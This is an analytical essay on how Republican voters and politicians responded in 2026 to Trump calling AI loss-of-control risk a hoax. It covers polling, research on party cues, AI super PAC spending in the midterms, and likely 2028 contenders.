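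The order on terminology was the most visible result, but it didn't change any rules on how companies build or test AI. The auditing requirement from the White House's SI Force, apparently the "AI Force" that Trump had promised in September, may matter more. Amodei had asked for three things, including outside audits, in the essay that Trump answered by calling the danger a hoax.

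## Do Republican voters follow Trump on AI?

After Trump called the danger a hoax, most Republicans still told pollsters they wanted stricter regulation of AI and cared more about safety than innovation. But their opinion of AI in general seems to have improved over the next few weeks, and far more of them were unsure about Trump's AI policy than opposed to it. Experiments on other issues suggest that he could win many of them over, though they would probably keep listening to people who warn about AI.

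### Why voters copy their leaders

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), an influential account of how leaders shape opinion, the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people don't have a settled view on most issues. They have a mix of half-remembered arguments and impressions, and they answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. A politician's message can become part of that mix only if a person hears it and accepts it. People who follow politics closely hear more messages, but they are also better at recognizing and rejecting those from the other party.

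Many Americans don't hear messages about AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on a survey from October 1 to 5, reports that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about Trump's order renaming AI. The people issuing warnings have a bigger problem, because most Americans don't know who they are. In the same survey, 65% were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei, while practically every voter knows who Trump is.

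In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz, another political scientist, used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters choose politicians who share their opinions or adopt the opinions of politicians they already like. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As voters learned where the candidates stood, they mostly changed their view of the proposal to match their candidate's rather than switching candidates. A Republican who supports Trump because of immigration could adopt his opinion of AI in the same way. Lenz also found that voters judge politicians by their performance, particularly on the economy. An AI disaster during Trump's presidency might therefore hurt him even among people who had believed him that there was nothing to fear.

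A leader's opinion should matter least where people can rely on their own experience, or where other people they trust disagree with him. Data centers fit the first condition, since voters can see them being built and read their own electricity bills. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on the day of most of the hoax posts, found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%. Even the strongest MAGA supporters opposed one by 42% to 25%. Trump's posts had praised data centers, but 47% of Republicans still opposed them in polling that week, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026).

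Loss of control is different because almost nobody has experienced it and voters can't check whether Trump or Hubinger is right. They have to decide whom to believe, so a leader cue should count for more here than on almost any other AI question. The second condition partly applies, because Hawley, Bannon and more than a dozen Republican lawmakers have publicly taken the danger more seriously than Trump does. But Vance and Johnson backed Trump, and a retiring senator's remark to a left-leaning news channel reaches far fewer Republicans than a Trump post.

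### Do loyal voters stop listening to arguments?

*Does Party Trump Ideology* (Barber and Pope, 2018) tested whether voters follow Trump, using policies on which he had made both liberal and conservative statements, such as the minimum wage. The researchers told some randomly chosen people that Trump supported the liberal policy, told others that he supported the conservative one, and asked a third group about the policy without mentioning him.

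Many Republicans moved in whichever direction Trump was said to favor. Those most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives. The last group is surprising, because principled conservatives should have resisted moving in a liberal direction. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty influences opinion more strongly than ideology does.

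A later paper, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, found that Republicans followed Trump less on issues they considered important, at least when he departed from the party's usual ideology. This exception doesn't help the dissenters much, because very few voters put AI among their top issues and Trump's dislike of new regulation is conventional Republican doctrine.

An experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), is more encouraging for the dissenters. It used 24 policy issues and 48 short messages containing arguments and evidence, and varied whether about 4,500 Americans saw a message, learned that their own party's leader (Trump or Biden) held the opposing position, or both. This tested whether party loyalty makes people less receptive to an argument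 when they know their leader disagrees with it.

Learning their leader's position changed people's attitudes, often by more than arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well with it as without it. As an invented example, suppose that half of Republicans support mandatory testing of AI models, that hearing of Trump's opposition lowers support by ten points, and that a good argument for testing raises it by five. If loyalty blocked the argument, support among Republicans who heard both would be 40%. If they weighed the two separately, it would be 45%, and the real results followed this second pattern. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand writes that arguments can still change minds, "even if only a little bit at a time".

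Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis with additional checks and got the same result. However, participants in the experiment faced less persuasion than voters do in real politics. According to MIT Sloan (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand acknowledged that they gave the leader's position without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply. A Republican who hears that AI risk is a hoax may also hear a podcast host argue for that claim at length.

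The two experiments are compatible. Trump can move Republicans toward his view of AI, and an informed warning can move the same people part of the way back. Their views then depend heavily on how often they hear each side, which gives a president an advantage.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether Trump or either party influences opinions on AI policy. Researchers could easily run one by asking randomly chosen Republicans about mandatory testing, telling one group that Trump supports it, a second that he opposes it and a third nothing about his position. ARI's spring poll named Trump but had no comparison group that answered the same questions without his name. In ARI's announcement of the results, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco stressed how closely Republicans agreed with Trump's statements in favor of safeguards. But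 anyone who agreed because Trump made the statements could also agree with him when he uses the word "hoax".

The Institute for Family Studies found that voters agreed more with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo than with one by Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the result doesn't show how much the speaker mattered. The comparison also left out Trump, the speaker who matters most to Republicans.

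### What Republicans said after the posts

The earliest poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, starting the day after Trump's main posts. Among Republicans, 77% approved of how he was handling his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure.

In the same poll, 73% of Republicans said that safety was their priority in AI and 18% chose innovation. Most Republicans could favor safety without being aware that they disagreed with Trump, because only 42% believed that he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% didn't know. In Zaller's terms, many of them had not yet received Trump's cue on AI.

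Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 29% of Republicans did so in a poll conducted from September 18 to 21, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats.

Reuters and Ipsos then polled registered voters for six days ending on October 5. Most voters wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter government regulation of AI. Yet only a third of Republicans said that the administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough. More than a quarter of Republicans must therefore support stricter regulation without saying that the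 administration takes the risks too lightly.

Trump met technology executives at the White House on September 29 and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. 商傳媒 describes it as a voluntary commitment to safety principles, including independent audits, with no stated penalty for breaking it. After that, a Republican who trusted Trump could believe either that the danger was fake or that he had dealt with it.

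The most direct evidence on whether Republicans accepted the word "hoax" comes from an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 40% of Democrats. So about one Republican in four clearly disagreed with the president a month after he had spoken. The rest didn't necessarily agree with him, since some may have thought the risk was moderate.

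Larger shares of Republicans worried about less dramatic outcomes. Majorities saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems or eliminate many jobs, and 55% thought it very possible that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI's help, rating that risk as high. This last outcome resembles the passive kind of loss of control. Even so, 51% of Republicans said AI was good for society, and 47% said it was bad.

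### Did Trump change anyone's mind?

To measure a change in opinion, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after, because small differences in wording can look like a real shift. In May 2026, 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, and in July 56% told YouGov the same. But everyone in the May results had picked one of three speeds, while about one person in ten in July had picked none of them, so the two polls probably offered different options. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives an October figure of 64%, but that figure covers all adults and comes from a different pollster.

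Navigator Research has the best before-and-after comparison. In December 2025, 55% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 38% unfavorably. By September 2026 they were evenly divided, at 47% to 48%. In the first days of October they were back to 54% and 39%. Their net rating of AI (favorable minus unfavorable) had risen 16 points in about a month, as one would expect if Trump's defense of the technology had reassured them.

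Other Americans warmed to AI as well, however. The net rating among everyone rose ten points. If Republicans and people who lean toward the party made up about 40% of the sample, the remaining 60% must have moved by about six points:

(10 − 0.4 × 16) / 0.6 = 6

Trump is an unlikely reason for Democrats to like AI more, so perhaps six of the Republicans' 16 points came from something else, such as the September panic dying down. That leaves about ten points that Trump might explain. With some 400 Republicans in each survey, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Navigator Research dates the earlier survey only to September, so some of those interviews may have taken place after the posts. The rebound is therefore only weak evidence that Trump had an effect. Republicans could also view AI favorably and still believe that people might lose control of it.

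The timing makes the problem worse because Trump replied within a week of the first warnings. Comparing a poll from August with one from late September would therefore show only the combined effect of the warnings and his reply. If the warnings had frightened an extra 8% of Republicans and Trump had then calmed the same number, the two polls would match, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

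Comparing Republicans with Democrats helps measure Trump's influence only if the warnings would otherwise have affected both parties equally. The comparison can also exaggerate his influence on Republicans. Some Democrats may have become more worried about AI because he called it safe, which would widen the gap between the parties even if no Republican had changed their mind.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with recent ones. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives were about as worried as they had been under Biden, so the gap is not evidence that Trump talked them out of their fear.

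Trump had also been promoting AI for well over a year before September. If Republicans took their views on AI from him, this should have had some effect, but the evidence conflicts. When Gallup asked about AI, the share of Republicans who expressed trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. But in Pew's surveys, Republicans became less doubtful about AI companies and about the government's ability to regulate them.

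The posts don't seem to have improved the public's view of Trump's record on AI. In the UMass survey, 57% of Americans said he handled the issue poorly. In November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of it and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Trump's new name for AI may make future polls even harder to compare. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. If Trump's use of the term catches on, people who are asked the same question next year may take it to mean AI in general.

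### COVID-19 vaccines

People who think Republican voters can defy Trump often cite the COVID-19 vaccines. His administration had paid to speed up their development, and he wanted credit for them. When he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. Republicans remained much less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated. At the time, other people Republicans trusted, including the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, were questioning the vaccines.

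Trump's endorsement may still have had some effect. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) tested a 27-second video made from his pro-vaccine remarks on Fox News. In October 2021, researchers spent $100,000 showing it as an advertisement to millions of YouTube users in randomly chosen counties. An average of 103 more people got vaccinated in each of the 1,014 counties where it ran, or about 104,000 in all, at roughly a dollar each. However, if the video had done nothing, chance would still have produced a result at least that good about one time in ten, so the evidence is weaker than most scientists want.

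The AI dispute resembles the vaccine dispute in that both involve large companies that many Republicans distrust, and in both, well-known conservatives contradicted Trump. But with vaccines, Trump was asking his supporters to take a precaution by getting an injection, while on AI he is asking them to stop worrying, which requires nothing of them today.

The start of the pandemic is a closer parallel. In February 2020 Trump played down the virus and told a rally that the Democrats' criticism of his response was "their new hoax". Many Republicans came to see the virus as less of a threat than Democrats did, and some who later refused the vaccine were arguably following what he had said first. A leader's reassurance is easy to accept when people can't see the danger. People eventually saw the harm the virus did, but most have never seen an AI agent do anything worse than make a mistake.

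### The Epstein files

Trump's supporters resisted him more successfully over Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had found no list of Epstein's clients and would release no more documents. Many of Trump's most loyal supporters were furious. He called the affair the "Jeffrey Epstein Hoax" and said he no longer wanted the support of people who had fallen for it.

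The attack failed. Four House Republicans, including Greene, joined the Democrats in signing a petition to force a vote on releasing the files. Once the petition had enough signatures, Trump followed his voters, reversing himself and telling Republicans to vote for the release. The House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1 in November 2025, and Trump signed it.

The similarities are encouraging for the dissenters. Trump used the same word, "hoax", threatened the same kind of people and ran into some of the same opponents, including Greene and Bannon. Calling something a hoax evidently doesn't end an argument among Republicans who already hold a strong opinion.

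Most of the conditions behind the demand for the Epstein files are missing on AI. Trump's supporters had talked about Epstein for years, and several people who went on to run his Justice Department and FBI had encouraged them to expect revelations. The voters most devoted to Trump were also among the angriest, while MAGA supporters are the least worried part of his coalition on AI. The Epstein demand was also simple, because releasing documents costs taxpayers little, gives China no advantage, and is something a member of Congress either supports or opposes. People who fear losing control of AI want anything from voluntary audits to a ban, and each of those policies would cost somebody money.

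### Free trade

Republicans' opinion of trade agreements fell sharply in Pew's surveys between 2015 and the autumn of 2016, as Trump campaigned against them. Some voters may have chosen Trump because they already agreed with him. But Lenz's work suggests that many would have changed their minds to match his, and an experiment has since shown that party cues can have this effect.

Ma and Miles (2025) asked people about a made-up free trade agreement, so nobody could have had a prior opinion about it. They randomly varied which party supposedly supported or opposed it. People who were told that their own party opposed the agreement, or that the other party supported it, were significantly less likely to support it.

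Like trade agreements, rules for frontier AI are long and technical, few voters will read them, and their benefits are hard to see even when they work. If Trump campaigned against an AI safety bill by name, Republican support for it could fall quickly, even if many Republicans tell pollsters they favor testing in general. Many were unsure about preemption even before September, so he may have the most room to persuade them on that issue.

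But on trade, Trump repeated one message for decades, and it matched what people in many industrial towns had seen happen to their factories. On AI, he ordered reviews of powerful models in June, called the danger a hoax in September, and two weeks later praised companies for promising to guard against it. Voters who want to follow him have to work out which position to adopt. He is also asking Republicans to side with technology executives. Navigator Research's October survey found that Republicans view Musk favorably, with a net rating of +31, but Zuckerberg unfavorably, at −12.

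Despite Trump's success on trade, his posts cannot hide the effect of tariffs from people who see it in the price of groceries. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists tariffs, AI and the war in Iran as subjects on which he was at odds with the public by September 2026.

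## What did the 2026 elections change, and who could lead the party next?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats took both the House and the Senate from Republicans for the first time since 2006, according to *Republican Trump Rival Taunts Nemesis After ‘Meteor Strike’* (McHardy, 2026). Two rival networks of AI donors had spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats won almost everywhere that night.

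The election result changes who controls Congress's agenda, but it has had much less effect on what Republicans say about losing control of AI. Few of those who explained the defeat mentioned AI, and those who did talked mainly about data centers and the economy.

### Two networks of donors

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates directly. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and most of it came from two networks, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

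Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings.

Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, who also runs ARI, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm. The nonprofit behind them said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, on the condition that the money not go toward influencing federal elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money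 to one of the super PACs.

The two networks divided their money between the parties very differently. The figures for Public First come from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) for its Republican arm and *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) for its Democratic arm. All totals run to early December.

| Spending on ads and other campaigning | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
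| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $7.0 million |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $18.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |

Leading the Future never paid to attack a Republican. Hawley wasn't up for reelection, and few Republican candidates were campaigning for strict rules on frontier AI, so the group may have had no obvious target. Still, a Republican who favored regulation had less reason to fear industry spending in 2026 than a Democrat did, but could also expect less help, because Public First spent more than twice as much on Democrats as on Republicans.

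Neither side is fully open about its money. Public First's nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and Anthropic's gift accounts for only a quarter of what the group said it had raised by June. On the industry side, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint that accuses two of Leading the Future's super PACs of sending nearly all their money to companies set up shortly after the PACs were. If the complaint is right, the filings show which candidates the money was meant to help but not who finally received it.

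### The Republican primaries

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, preferred to back likely winners. In Texas it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, once the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, and $511,025 on another House candidate. Both avoided a runoff by winning more than half the vote, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races were never close. In North Carolina it spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, who won by five points.

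The network then moved into three more House primaries, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates, according to Fox News. If those two won, it would be hard to tell whether the advertisements or Trump's endorsement had helped them more.

Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes Fairshake's claimed success rate of about 92% largely to its backing of favorites. The group won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence that it can change results. The money can still buy goodwill, since a new member of Congress will probably return a call from someone who spent half a million dollars on her behalf.

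Public First's Republican arm, Defending Our Values, spent $7.88 million on ten candidates. It spent the most, $1.49 million, supporting Carlos De La Cruz, a House candidate in Texas. In one Florida district, it spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer and $740,265 opposing Daniel Franzese.

It also spent almost $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, who released the outline of the SAFE AI Act a few weeks after the election. Political groups usually look for candidates who already agree with them, but the order of events can't show whether that happened here or whether safety donors' money led her to sponsor the bill.

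In Oklahoma, both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican, for the Senate. Defending Our Values spent $808,341 on him and American Mission spent $473,518, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The two groups disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, so at least one was probably trying to win favor with a likely senator.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. The industry-backed group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

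### The general election

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The groups weren't short of money. Leading the Future (2026) reported having $51.1 million at the end of March, and Stan says it still had just over $20 million after the election.

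It spent heavily in only one competitive race, putting $5.2 million into supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Nearly half came from Building the Future, a super PAC formed late in the campaign to help candidates who support data centers. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists Graham as the only candidate that committee spent money on. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried easily.

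Andrews's advertisements portrayed Graham as Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting his data center than in reducing the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). This attack did not warn that AI might escape human control.

Newsweek had also rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election, 13 (87%) were boosters. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, one would expect about 12 of any 15 losers to be boosters even if voters had ignored AI.

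AI policy skepticism didn't reliably protect Republicans either. Susan Collins, who helped sponsor the amendment that deleted the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, lost in Maine. The AI industry also wasn't alone in wasting money. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

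#### The data center ballot measures

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. This is strong evidence that they dislike the local effects, such as higher electricity bills and heavy water use, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they fear losing control of AI.

Some people who voted against data centers may have been worried about rogue AI, but the results don't show how many had that in mind rather than their wells. A town that blocks a data center mostly changes where the company builds it, which would do little for someone whose main fear was superintelligence.

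#### What an exit poll could have shown

Nobody appears to have published exit poll results on whether AI affected people's votes and, if so, whether they were thinking of jobs, electricity, children or loss of control. Claims that an AI backlash decided the midterms therefore depend on individual races and pre-election polls. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. That is plausible, particularly in South Carolina, but Democrats also won where data centers were hardly an issue, so the anger may have increased their margins in races they would have won anyway.

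### Mike Rogers in Michigan

Mike Rogers, the Trump-backed Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for slower AI development and lost. His race is poor evidence that caution doesn't win votes, though Republicans who want faster development could cite it as proof.

Rogers, a former congressman, narrowly lost a Senate race in 2024. In his second attempt, he argued that he was more qualified and less extreme than the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, according to *Mike Rogers 2.0* (Gibbons, 2026). On August 20, he said Michigan should "take a pause" on data centers. He wanted a one-year state moratorium but opposed a federal ban, according to *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026). Cama called this a massive shift that set Rogers apart from most of his party.

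On data centers, Rogers had gone further than El-Sayed, who wanted strict standards but no large-scale moratorium. However, the moratorium Rogers backed would have to pass in Michigan's state government, where a United States senator has no vote. By backing it, Rogers showed voters whose side he was on but promised little that he could deliver.

El-Sayed also campaigned on controlling AI. His plan, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), came out on October 13 and began with the break-in at Hugging Face. Voters worried about rogue AI therefore did not have to choose Rogers. The race would have been a better test if El-Sayed had dismissed the danger as Trump did, though it would still have been only one race.

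The larger problem is that nobody can know how Rogers would have done without his position on AI. If anger at Trump had cost every Republican six points and calling for caution had gained Rogers two, he would have finished four points worse than in 2024, and his position would have looked like a failure even though it had helped. Or voters may have found his sudden change of mind in August insincere, which could have cost him votes in a race he was losing anyway.

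To separate these effects, researchers would need many similar races in which some Republicans called for caution and others didn't. Even then, candidates who are behind may be more likely to try an unusual position, which would make caution look like a cause of defeat. A randomized experiment like the one by the Institute for Family Studies would avoid that problem if it tested positions on loss of control.

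### Whom did Republicans blame?

Two days after the election, the Newsweek article *Where Republicans are laying blame for midterm loss* (Rahman, 2026) collected the party's explanations. "The reason we lost is the war," Vance wrote, meaning the war with Iran. To win voters back, he proposed ending the war, dealing with the cost of living, putting America first and changing the country's relationship with Israel. Trump conceded that the war had hurt by raising gasoline prices but said he would do it again. He declined to take the defeat personally because he "wasn't on the ballot".

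DeSantis and Greene blamed Trump more directly. DeSantis called the result a rebuke of the president and Congress, and said many Republicans had stayed home because their party had accomplished so little. Greene called it "a total referendum on Trump". She cited the Epstein files, the war, tariffs and his favors to rich donors. She did not cite AI, although she had fought the moratorium on state AI laws a year and a half earlier.

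Cruz came closer to the subject when he said that data centers were turning "billionaires into centibillionaires" while ordinary people's electricity bills soared. The complaint could have come from Bannon, which was striking because Cruz had led the campaign to override state AI laws. But it was about who profits from AI and who pays for it, and someone can object to that and still want Congress to block state safety laws.

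Only DeSantis named AI itself. EconoTimes' *DeSantis Says GOP Campaigns Missed Voters’ Economic and AI Concerns* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he called the defeat "close to an extinction-level event" for the party. He said Republican campaigns had missed voters' concerns about jobs, the economy and AI, and attributed Democrats' gains partly to candidates who raised questions about AI rules and data centers.

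Hawley blamed the Republican defeats on cuts to rural health care and the abandonment of working people. He said doing such things would "get your butt kicked", according to ABC News' *Republicans dazed by midterm election defeats grapple with what went wrong* (2026). His explanation did not include rogue agents, though he had spent much of September warning about them.

These accounts are weak evidence of why people voted as they did, because most of the speakers blamed something they already opposed. They are better evidence of what ambitious Republicans think will be useful to say next. Those Republicans seem to see some appeal in talking about electricity bills and jobs, but very little in talking about losing control of AI.

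Democrats flipped more than 40 Republican-held House seats, and most of the remaining House Republicans represent very conservative districts where Trump is still popular. They chose Jim Jordan of Ohio, one of Trump's closest allies, as their next leader. Senate Republicans kept Thune as their leader after Hawley and a few others failed to delay the choice. ABC News found that few Republicans in either chamber wanted a full break with Trump.

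### What changes hands in January 2027?

When the new Congress begins on January 3, Democrats will schedule votes and run the committees. Cruz will no longer decide when the Commerce Committee takes up an AI bill, and Thune will no longer decide whether the Senate votes on it. Democrats will also control the budget package and the annual defense bill, the two routes Republicans used to try to pass preemption in 2025.

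Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify. Altman declined to appear before Hawley's subcommittee in September, but a determined Democratic chair could make refusal much harder. Democrats could also demand the administration's records of its informal tests of frontier models, including its reasons for asking OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship but may get more done. Republican leaders never gave his bill with Blumenthal the vote he wanted, and Democratic leaders have little reason to refuse one. A law passed mainly with Democratic votes would protect people just as well, though it would be poor evidence that Republicans had changed their position.

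Some Democrats want to go much further. On December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for a pause on advanced AI development, data center construction and chip sales to China. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she told TIME (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She may be right about federal law. But if a pause becomes known as a Democratic demand, Republicans who privately favor strict rules will find them harder to defend in a primary.

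Trump can still veto bills, and overriding him in the House would take 290 votes if every member took part. Democrats won 215 seats in 2024, so a net gain of 40 would give them 255, and they would still need 35 Republicans. They could make a veto harder for Trump by attaching AI rules to a bill he wants, such as the defense bill. Republicans tried the same tactic with preemption, but it failed because members of their own party objected.

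Trump also keeps control of the agencies. He can continue, strengthen or abandon the reviews of powerful models he ordered in June, and the Justice Department can keep suing states over their AI laws. His SI Force can keep asking companies to hire outside auditors. Congress could refuse to fund some of this, but he can veto spending bills too.

Even if a safety law survived, Trump's appointees would have to enforce it. Most current proposals let the government block a dangerous model but never require it to, so an official who thinks the danger is a hoax could choose never to block one. A Democratic Senate can reject Trump's nominees, which gives it some influence over who that official is.

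### How parties change their positions

In *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), the political scientist David Karol explains how parties change sides on issues. He treats a party as a coalition of groups that care intensely about particular issues, and politicians as those who hold it together.

Sometimes a group already in a party's coalition changes its mind, and politicians follow. American labor unions used to support free trade, but they turned against it as imports threatened their members' jobs, and Democratic politicians moved with them. Sometimes politicians adopt a cause to win a group over, as Republicans did when they courted religious opponents of abortion. Where no organized group cares much, leaders have more freedom to change position to win over ordinary voters.

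Karol also found that parties often change without replacing their politicians, because those in office adapt. George H. W. Bush, for example, had supported abortion rights but came to oppose abortion after he joined Ronald Reagan's ticket in 1980. The dissenters would therefore do better to convince Republicans like Cruz that a different position is politically safer than to try to defeat every accelerationist in a primary.

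On AI, the donors are the newest group in the coalition. Technology investors moved toward Trump in 2024, and they want light regulation, among other things, in return. Their money matters most in primaries for safe seats, where a few hundred thousand dollars can introduce an unknown candidate. Leading the Future spent much of its money in these races. Graham's defeat may therefore have weakened the donors' influence over the party less than it seems. But White argues that such groups get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of being targeted next, and that fear is harder to maintain after a public failure. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

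The activists on the other side belong to religious and pro-family groups, which have a much longer history in the party and have spent decades helping Republicans win elections. Many of these groups now distrust AI companies because of what chatbots do to children. If they came to care about AI as much as they care about abortion, Republican politicians would have to take notice.

These groups can often get what they want without anyone addressing loss of control. The White House framework of March 2026 would have blocked state rules on developing AI models, as investors wanted, while letting states protect children, as pro-family groups wanted. Karol's theory may explain why politicians like this kind of bargain, which gives each group what it cares about most. No large group in the Republican coalition yet puts loss of control first. Bannon and Humans First talk about it, but neither has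 the investors' money or the churches' local organization.

A presidential nominee could change this balance. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so a nominee could take either side without losing many votes. The nominee also shapes the platform, raises money from donors and influences the views of the party's voters more than any other leader does. If elected, the nominee would appoint the officials who decide what to do about a dangerous model.

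### The 2028 field

Hindustan Times' *Republican blame game starts after midterms setback* (2026) describes possible candidates already positioning themselves to succeed Trump, while most of the blame for the party's defeat fell on the White House. On AI, these candidates differ more in their complaints than in what they would do to prevent humans from losing control of it.

Vance has kept his position the most flexible, giving his "Frankenstein" warning in September and comparing AI regulation to pandemic measures in October. Galbraith sees this half-skeptical stance as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. It lets Vance sound worried to religious voters without promising any law to investors' opponents. His plan for recovering after the midterms doesn't mention AI, which suggests he doesn't yet think the issue will decide his future.

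Hawley is the only likely contender who has sponsored a bill that explicitly deals with loss of control. His line at the September hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it," would work as a campaign slogan and is easier to explain than his proposal to make the Energy Department test frontier models. His weakness is his standing within the party. He couldn't persuade Republican senators even to delay their leadership election, and donors who paid to elect accelerationists would have good reason to oppose him.

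DeSantis has the clearest post-election message on AI. He has said that Republicans lost partly because they ignored voters' concerns about it. His proposals in Florida mostly protect consumers, children and towns that don't want data centers, and none of them would stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control. His term as governor ends in January, which will give him time to campaign but leave him without an office where he could show what he would do about AI.

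Cruz has worked for two years to override state AI laws, and his complaint about data centers doesn't mean he has given up that goal. In the talks with Thune, he has accepted that the government should address catastrophic risks, though he described them as biological and nuclear threats. He could run as the candidate who wants lower electricity bills, strict federal rules against AI-made weapons, and no state rules on developing models. That combination would appeal to many Republicans, and it would leave companies largely responsible for managing the risk of losing control of AI.

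Secretary of State Marco Rubio's views are the hardest to determine. He doesn't appear to have set out a position on loss of control separate from Trump's, and his job requires him to defend the president's foreign policy, including the rejection of any global control of AI. Like Vance, he has ties to the populist think tank American Compass. If Rubio runs, he will have to say whether he would negotiate a verified agreement with China to limit AI.
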